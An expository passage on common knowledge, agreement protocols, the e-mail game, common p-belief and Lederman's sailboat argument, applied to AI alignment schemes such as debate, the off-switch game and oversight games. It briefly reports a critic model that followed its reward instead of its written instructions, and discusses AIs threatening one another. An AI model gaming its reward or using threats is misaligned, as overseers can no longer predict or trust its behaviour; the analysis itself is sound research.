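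In the patch example, the human gives a 0.6 probability that the patch will work on each old server, and the AI answers 0.2. If 60% of such patches work, the AI is not calibrated and has to raise its predictions. If 40% work, the human also has to lower its own. Neither needs to know the other's prior or evidence, or even whether the other is calibrated, since each can check its own predictions against the outcomes. The guarantee still requires both to be calibrated.

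Collina and colleagues give an efficient method that turns any prediction model into one that is approximately calibrated against any partner, but no similar method can be applied to the doctor. If both sides round their predictions to the nearest tenth, there are 121 possible pairs to check in each round of the protocol, and the doctor may not have seen enough patients to correct her errors in all of them.

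They therefore also describe a version in which the doctor names only the treatment she considers best. The two sides agree when each thinks the other's choice is within ε of the best. Agreement takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 in our example, however many outcomes the predictions cover. The results extend to larger groups, where it is enough for one central party to be calibrated with each of the others.

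The method needs many similar cases with visible outcomes, so it cannot help with a question that arises only once. The fraction δ of days without agreement may include the most dangerous ones. An AI calibrated on ordinary cases could also behave differently on an unusual one. For a single conversation, Collina and colleagues recover a similar bound only by assuming that both sides share a correct prior and update perfectly from it.

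### Nayebi's comparison of frameworks

The AAAI paper compares eight frameworks on ten properties. This table shows six of the properties for seven of the frameworks.

| Framework | No common prior | Approximate agreement | Several tasks | More than two agents | Uses full history | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Aaronson | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
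| Almost common priors | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assistance games | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Debate | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Collina and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nayebi | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table is right that assistance games assume a common prior, but some of its other entries are harsh. Policies in an assistance game may use the whole history, though some optimal pair of policies does not need it. The table does not credit almost common priors with approximate agreement, although Hellman's theorem limits how much people can disagree when their priors are close. It also does not credit Collina and colleagues' protocol with handling several tasks, although the protocol can settle d quantities in one conversation of at most d/(ε²δ) rounds. The paper's text also calls their scheme "two-agent", which contradicts the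 table.

Debate is hard to place in such a table because its proofs are about whether the judge reaches the right verdict, and the debaters never have to agree. Prover-estimator debate, which Nayebi includes in this row, also works with probabilities and allows for small errors. Li and colleagues have since proved a lower bound for debate.

None of the ten columns covers whether the agents must have common knowledge of each other's partitions, or whether the answer they agree on is correct. Nayebi's framework has a "yes" in all ten columns but would fail on both of these criteria. Collina and colleagues' protocol doesn't need this common knowledge, and it makes predictions more accurate.

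## When common knowledge is only approximate

Collina and colleagues' protocol needs unusually little shared knowledge. Most of the other schemes assume more than a real person and a real AI will ever have. Designers can sometimes ignore a small shortfall because it does little harm, but in other cases it does great harm. In one famous game, a 1% chance of losing a message costs two people either about 2% of their possible joint earnings or all of them, depending on whether their computers confirm the messages.

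### The e-mail game

Ariel Rubinstein published the e-mail game in 1989. In a version with simpler payoffs, Lizzi and Joanna want to have dinner where their favourite chef, Aldo, is cooking. He is equally likely to be at either of two restaurants, and only Lizzi knows which. Staying at home is worth 0. If both go to Aldo's restaurant, each gets 1. Anyone who goes out and does not meet the other there gets −2. If p is the chance of meeting there, going out is worth p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, so staying at home is better unless p is at least 2/3.

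Lizzi sends Joanna a message that names the restaurant. Joanna's computer automatically confirms it, Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each message fails with probability ε. If ε is 0.01, 99 messages arrive on average. The following argument nevertheless keeps both of them at home:

1. If Joanna has received nothing, either restaurant could be the right one. Going out is worth at most 3 · 1/2 − 2 = −1/2, so she stays at home.
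2. If Lizzi has received no confirmation, either her message failed, with probability ε, or it arrived and the confirmation failed, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that Joanna has received nothing is therefore ε/(ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε), which is more than 1/2. Joanna would then be at home, so Lizzi stays at home too.
3. If Joanna has received the first message and nothing since, the same calculation makes it more likely than not that Lizzi has no confirmation and is at home. So Joanna stays at home.
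4. The argument repeats for every larger number of messages.

After 20 messages, both know where Aldo is, each knows that the other knows, and so on for about 20 levels, but they still act as if nobody had sent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives the induction for payoffs closer to the original, where at each step the risky choice is worth less than −1 and the safe one 0. The result does not depend on the oddities of the e-mail system, since *Faulty Communication* finds that it also holds when messages are timed more realistically, and for groups of more than two who meet publicly but never all together.

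Now suppose Lizzi sends one message and Joanna doesn't confirm it. If Joanna goes whenever she gets the message, going is worth 0.99 · 1 − 0.01 · 2 = 0.97 to Lizzi. Joanna gets 1 if the message arrives and stays at home if it doesn't. Neither can gain by changing her policy, so this is an equilibrium. Both staying at home is also an equilibrium, but Lizzi can write that she will be at the restaurant, and she has no reason to lie. They nearly always have dinner, even though Lizzi does not know that Joanna knows where Aldo is.

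With confirmations switched on, they could still agree to ignore them. By our calculation, the agreement would then unravel in small steps.

| Policy | Lizzi's average payoff | Joanna's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both ignore confirmations | 0.970 | 0.990 |
| Lizzi stays at home if she has no confirmation | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Joanna also stays at home if she has only the first message | 0.951 | 0.970 |

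Each change leaves the person who makes it 0.01 better off and the other about 0.03 worse off. After two changes, both are worse off than at the start, and Lizzi has a reason to make the next one.

### Common p-belief

The number of levels is a poor measure of how close two people are to common knowledge. A better one is how strongly they believe the fact at every level. In the notation of Aumann's partitions, person i p-believes E, meaning that she gives it a probability of at least p, at the states in

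Bᵢᵖ(E) = {ω : P(E | Pᵢ(ω)) ≥ p}.

E is common p-belief if everyone p-believes E, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes E, and so on. As with common knowledge, this endless list is equivalent to a single condition: some event F has happened, and whenever F happens, everyone p-believes both F and E.

Suppose Lizzi sends a single message, and let F be the event that it arrives. If it arrives, Joanna is certain of F and Lizzi gives it a probability of 0.99, so it is common 0.99-belief that Joanna knows the restaurant. With confirmations, no such F exists for large p. However many messages have arrived, each person assigns a probability of only (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), or 0.4975, to the other having received her latest message. Confirmations add levels of knowledge but reduce p from 0.99 to less than 0.5, and dinner requires a p of at least 2/3.

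Dov Monderer and Dov Samet developed this approach in 1989. They showed that if the players have common p-belief about which game they are in, for high enough p, they can play almost as they would with common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stronger and a weaker form of this result. Without confirmations, neither player wants to deviate even after seeing her own messages, but with confirmations the players can only come close to equilibrium as judged before they see any messages. In our version, Lizzi expects beforehand to gain only 0.01 by breaking the agreement to ignore confirmations, because she rarely lacks one. On an evening when she lacks one, she gains 0.51 by staying at home.

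Monderer and Samet also extended Aumann's agreement theorem. If two people have a common prior and their estimates of an event's probability are common p-belief, the estimates differ by at most 2(1 − p), which is 0.02 when p = 0.99.

Common p-belief requires each person to assign probability at least p to all the levels of belief together, not just to each level separately. Joanna may think with probability 0.9 that Lizzi believes something, and with probability 0.9 that Lizzi believes that Joanna believes it, but only with probability 0.8 that both are true. Each chain of "believes that" then meets the 0.9 threshold, but common 0.9-belief fails. The Encyclopedia's article treats the two conditions as equivalent, which is correct for knowledge but not for p below 1. Morris (1999) worked out which definition is relevant to equilibrium, which to players who keep adjusting to each other, and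 which to agreement and no-trade results.

### How remote beliefs can select the outcome

Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007 that the e-mail game is not an isolated case. Their theorem concerns rationalizable moves, those compatible with common knowledge of payoffs and rationality. It assumes that every move would be dominant in some conceivable circumstances. For any rationalizable move and any number k, one can then change a player's beliefs so that this move becomes the only rationalizable one. The change can be as small as one likes in the first k levels of belief, but the higher levels may have to change more.

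The dinner example can illustrate this if we change the story so that going out is the only rational choice. Suppose Joanna and Lizzi now both know where Aldo is. On 60% of evenings Joanna works at his restaurant, so she is there anyway. On the other evenings she messages Lizzi to say she is off duty, the two exchange confirmations, and each message fails with probability 0.6.

If Lizzi hears nothing, the probability that Joanna is working is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 · 0.6), or 0.71, which is above 2/3, so Lizzi goes. If Joanna is off duty and gets no confirmation, she believes with probability 1/(2 − 0.6), again 0.71, that Lizzi heard nothing and is on her way. So Joanna goes too, and the argument extends by induction to every number of messages, as before.

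Suppose 20 messages happen to arrive in each story. In both, the two women know to about 20 levels that Joanna is free and that both know where Aldo is. Yet they must stay at home in the first story and go in the second. An observer who could check only the first 20 levels of their beliefs could not predict whether they would go.

This does not contradict Monderer and Samet. They require belief of the same strength at every level, whereas Weinstein and Yildiz fix beliefs only up to a finite level.

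### Which guarantees are at risk

Neither result affects a guarantee that rests on a dominant strategy, such as deference in Nayebi's single-round game or honest play in Li and colleagues' debate. Such a strategy is best whatever the other side believes, so errors in higher-order beliefs don't change it.

The off-switch theorem also avoids the problem Weinstein and Yildiz identify, because it uses only the robot's belief about what the human will do. But a small change in that belief can still greatly reduce the human's payoff. In the earlier example with a fallible human, the robot waits if it estimates her error rate at 0.39 and acts if it estimates 0.41. If the true rate is 0.05, that difference reduces her payoff from 5.5 to 2.

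Guarantees are most exposed when they need both sides to settle on one of several equilibria, as with a pedagogic human and a pedagogic robot, or Tong's warehouse robot and its operator. Testing a few levels of each side's beliefs about the other cannot establish which equilibrium they will reach. Common p-belief can protect such a guarantee, but the p required depends on the payoffs. In the example from *The Oversight Game*, the probability each side needed to assign to the other's cooperation was at most 0.002, so even the 0.4975 that was too low in the dinner example would be ample. A designer can therefore make coordination more robust by lowering the penalty for cooperating alone, which may be easier than improving what the two sides know.

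In agreement protocols, slightly imperfect common knowledge of the estimates matters little, because the estimates can differ by at most 2(1 − p). This bound does not apply when the priors differ. In the software-patch example, both sides understood each other perfectly, but their estimates remained 0.4 apart.

### Whether anyone has common knowledge

The simplest argument that nobody ever has common knowledge is that it requires certainty at every level. If Lizzi thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that Joanna missed an announcement, the announcement is not common knowledge between them. Uncertainty about timing can also prevent common knowledge. Suppose a message is sure to arrive but takes either one or two seconds, and carries no time stamp. Each further level of "she knows that I know" then takes another second, so the two sides never reach common knowledge, which requires infinitely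 many levels.

A more familiar objection to common knowledge is that a finite mind cannot hold infinitely many beliefs. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, rejects this objection, although he is himself sceptical of common knowledge. Anyone who knows that there are no unicorns also knows, for every number n above zero, that there are not exactly n unicorns. The infinitely many beliefs that common knowledge requires might take just as little effort.

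Lederman's own argument is about how things look. Roman and Columba, two perfect reasoners on a game show, see a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then a second boat chosen at random. If the second mast is taller and both press a button, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone, or when the second mast is not taller, pays $100. The second mast is 300 cm tall, and both players can see it and each other. If any fact is public, it is that the second mast is taller.

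But people see heights slightly differently. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 299 cm tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she knew, it would look 298 cm tall to Roman. After 200 steps the chain reaches 100 cm, so they do not have common knowledge that the mast is taller than the test. This argument holds even if each knows his or her own mind perfectly, because every step relies only on one person's ignorance of the other's mind.

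This argument can also apply to common p-belief. Suppose that each person sees the height with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and that all heights over a wide range are equally likely. By our calculation, 0.99-belief then fails after about 60 levels. But pressing the button is worthwhile as long as the other player presses with probability above 1/11, and belief of that strength holds at every level, so the players can press without common knowledge or anything very close to it.

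This fits Lederman's wider view that coordination does not need common knowledge. According to the Encyclopedia, he traces the e-mail paradox to the assumption that the players have common knowledge of their rationality. If Lizzi has one confirmation, she knows that Joanna has the message. If she also thinks Joanna is at least 2/3 likely to ignore the induction and go, she should go too.

Knowing each other's reasoning can even leave people worse off. Suppose two people each name an amount from $0 to $100. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named it gets $10 extra unless they tie. If each expects the other to name $80, both name $79 and receive $79. If each reasons through every round of undercutting and knows that the other will too, both name $0 and receive nothing.

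### The defence of common knowledge

Defenders of common knowledge have attacked both Lederman's chain and his idea of what it means for something to be public. According to the Encyclopedia, Daniel Immerman replies that people can often rule out a whole range of appearances in advance. If Roman and Columba knew that someone had stolen every mast between 100 and 300 cm, the chain would stop at that gap. Such gaps also preserve common p-belief, since a person who sees a mast of about 300 cm can then be nearly sure that the other sees one on the same side of the gap. Thomason treats the doubt about common knowledge as a form of scepticism, which calls for a philosophical remedy rather than a technical one.

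Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, accept Lederman's chain and deny that it matters. They return to David Lewis, whose theory begins with a shared situation A, such as two people with a clear view of the stage and of each other. It has four conditions:

1. If A holds, everyone has reason to believe that it does.
2. Anyone with reason to believe A has reason to believe that the others do too.
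3. Anyone with reason to believe A has reason to believe B, for example that the mast is taller than 100 cm.
4. Everyone draws the same conclusions from A, and has reason to expect this of the others.

These imply that everyone has reason to believe B, reason to believe that the others have reason to believe B, and so on without end, so one public situation gives people the reasons at every level. A person can have reason to believe something without being able to rule out that it is false, so Roman can have all these reasons while Lederman's chain runs below 100 cm.

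This explains well why the height seems public, but it is less help to someone who relies on a proof, because a reason to believe has no fixed strength. For example, whether Lizzi should go to dinner depends on whether her reasons add up to 2/3.

### How many levels people track

*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) tested whether people reason from public events in this way. In the first study, 60 people read short stories about Edward and Sally. In one, the two see a car crash while standing together. In another, Sally learns about the crash on a call with her roommate, who tells her that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know about the call. Participants then rated how certain they were that Edward had various thoughts, from "A car crash just happened" to thoughts with six nested levels of knowledge.

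When the crash was public, average certainty was 87.7% for the event itself, 76.2% for two levels, 74.1% for four and 72.5% for six. About three quarters of the fall came between the event itself and two levels. If people had worked through the levels one at a time, certainty would probably have fallen more steeply from two to six.

The researchers also showed participants a thought with 18 levels, which nobody could follow, and asked which of three commentators they agreed with. The first said Edward and Sally had the knowledge no matter how many levels were added, the second said they did not, and the third had no idea. In the public version, 63.3% chose the first commentator, as did 23.3% in the version with the roommate, where that answer was wrong. A second study asked 57 people the same question about cartoons of two security guards. When the guards could see each other, 89.5% chose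 the first commentator, compared with 17.5% when neither guard knew the other was there.

Lederman could accept all of this, since people may be wrong to attribute so much knowledge to each other. But it suggests that people coordinate by treating a public event as settling the matter, without the reasoning about higher levels of knowledge that prevents coordination in the e-mail game.

Some participants thought characters had shared knowledge that those characters could not have had, and two of the three researchers made a similar mistake when they designed the second study. These errors also matter for alignment schemes, because a person may wrongly assume that an AI knows what she meant or knows she was only testing it. The experiments did not cover AIs, so it is unknown how often this happens.

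### Working out why a speaker said something

A public statement also needs interpretation. Kovařík and Carey's judge could learn much more from a short debate by asking why each debater chose to reveal certain facts. Any computer program is limited in how well it can do this, even if its hypotheses include a perfect model of the speaker.

Suppose a listener who obeys the laws of probability is certain the speaker is honest, and gives some positive probability to the speaker being a machine that prints every theorem of arithmetic. If the speaker is that machine, it will eventually state every provable claim, and each will be true because the speaker is honest. Conditional on this hypothesis, the listener must therefore give each provable claim a probability of 1 and each refutable claim a probability of 0, before hearing any of them. A program that could calculate these probabilities could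 also sort provable claims from refutable ones, and logicians have proved that no program can do this.

To understand why the speaker said one thing, the listener may need to know everything the speaker will ever say. This argument is about the worst case. A listener can consider only simple speakers or use rough estimates, and people do both. But the argument still means that a scheme cannot assume a judge will always correctly allow for every way an AI might select its evidence.

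### Mechanisms that work for any beliefs

One repair is to design the rules so that a participant's best choice does not depend on her beliefs about the others. The economist Robert Wilson argued in 1987 that game theory would progress by reducing, step by step, the common knowledge that its practical applications require. In an auction where the winner pays her own bid, someone who values a painting at 10 should bid less than 10, and how much less depends on what she expects others to bid. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, bidding 10 is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid would serve her better, whatever the others bid.

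Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris asked in 2005 when a mechanism can reach its goal whatever the participants believe about each other. They proved that, for a broad class of problems, each participant must find honesty best even after learning everyone else's private information, provided that the others are honest. When each person's payoff depends only on her own information, this means honesty must be a dominant strategy.

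Otherwise participants still have to expect honesty from each other, so the condition removes the need for shared priors but not the need to predict policies. Bergemann and Morris also keep one large common-knowledge assumption, about which types are possible and how payoffs depend on them. A mechanism of this kind would not protect against the sign error in Carey's example, which gives the AI the wrong payoffs.

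Robustness can also reduce performance. Ranking the debaters' arguments works regardless of what they know about each other, but its error was higher than that of highlighting when each knew the other's cases. Some problems have no robust solution. When a person signals for tea or coffee with a red or green light, the right light depends on how the robot will interpret it, so neither light can be a dominant choice.

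### Publishing the rules and learning from play

The obvious remedy for a code of that kind is to publish it, which can help even if it doesn't reach everyone. In the block-building game, if a manual explaining the pedagogic robot's code reached half of all people and the rest stayed literal, that robot would build the right shape 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the literal robot.

A published rule helps only if people believe the system follows it. Kenton and colleagues' critic followed its reward rather than its written instructions, so anyone who had read only the instructions could have mispredicted its behaviour.

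The e-mail game also suggests keeping the rule simple. Lizzi and Joanna do well if their plan depends on one message and badly if it depends on an unlimited series of them. The Encyclopedia cites Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson's finding that people stop attending to long series if reading messages takes effort. Treating "five or more messages" as a single category would also work. By our calculation, if both go out only in that case, Joanna then believes with probability 0.99 that Lizzi will be there. But each must trust the other not to look at the exact number, so this plan also needs some shared understanding.

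Experience can replace much of the reasoning about levels. If Lizzi initially treats every rate at which Joanna might turn up as equally likely, two successful dinners raise her estimate for the next to 3/4, which is high enough for her to go without a theory of what Joanna thinks. But on the first evening her estimate is only 1/2, and her expected payoff from going out is −1/2. If neither of them ever goes, they can't learn from experience.

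A track record also stops applying when one side changes. A company may replace its AI with a new version overnight, and a hundred successes with the old one are then weak evidence of how the new one interprets a signal. People change more slowly, but they adapt to what they think the AI will tolerate.

### Choosing priors and equilibria in advance

When different organisations build AIs that will meet, the builders could settle in advance what the AIs will expect of each other. One problem, even if all the builders want a fair outcome, is equilibrium selection, since many sets of policies may be stable and fair. In Chicken, one company might train its AIs with a rule that the older system insists and the newer one yields, while another trains its AIs with a rule that the larger system insists. Each rule works well within the company that uses it. But when an older, smaller system from the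 first company meets a newer, larger one from the second, both insist and both get 0.

The prior selection problem is that AIs may assign different probabilities to facts about each other that neither can observe. Suppose one AI threatens another. The target loses 40 if it gives in and 100 if the threat is carried out, so it gives in only if it assigns a probability above 0.4 to the threatener being committed. A threatener that can commit does so only if it expects the target to give in.

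If both put that probability at 0.3 and each knows this, the threatener expects a refusal and makes no threat. If both put it at 0.5, the target gives in. But if the threatener puts it at 0.5 and assumes the target does too, while the target puts it at 0.3, the threatener commits and the target refuses, which is the worst outcome. This can happen even if both started from reasonable priors.

To solve this, the AIs' builders could agree on a procedure that calculates one probability from data both sides can see, and require both AIs to use it in dangerous disputes. Averaging the probabilities the AIs report would not work, because the target gains by understating its own.

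Critics of this approach object that builders who can coordinate so closely might as well build a single AI. They also think that talk of priors and equilibria obscures the simpler problem that each AI does not know who its partner is. They expect solutions that assume ideal reasoners to fail with the partners an AI will meet in practice. Defenders answer that companies could agree on a few critical procedures without agreeing on everything, and that having many AIs avoids a single point of failure. They add that a method that fails even for ideal reasoners is unlikely to work for worse ones.

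The two sides also disputed whether two AIs can both have proper probabilistic beliefs about each other, since each would then need beliefs about itself. Harsanyi's construction shows that they can if both use the same list of possible states, including each other's possible states of mind. All the beliefs about beliefs are then well defined, even if the priors differ.

The criticism that agents don't know their partners is stronger when one of the partners is a person. Two companies can, in principle, give their AIs the same prior, but an AI that works with people has to rely on an estimate of what they believe and how they will respond, because no company can set its customers' priors.
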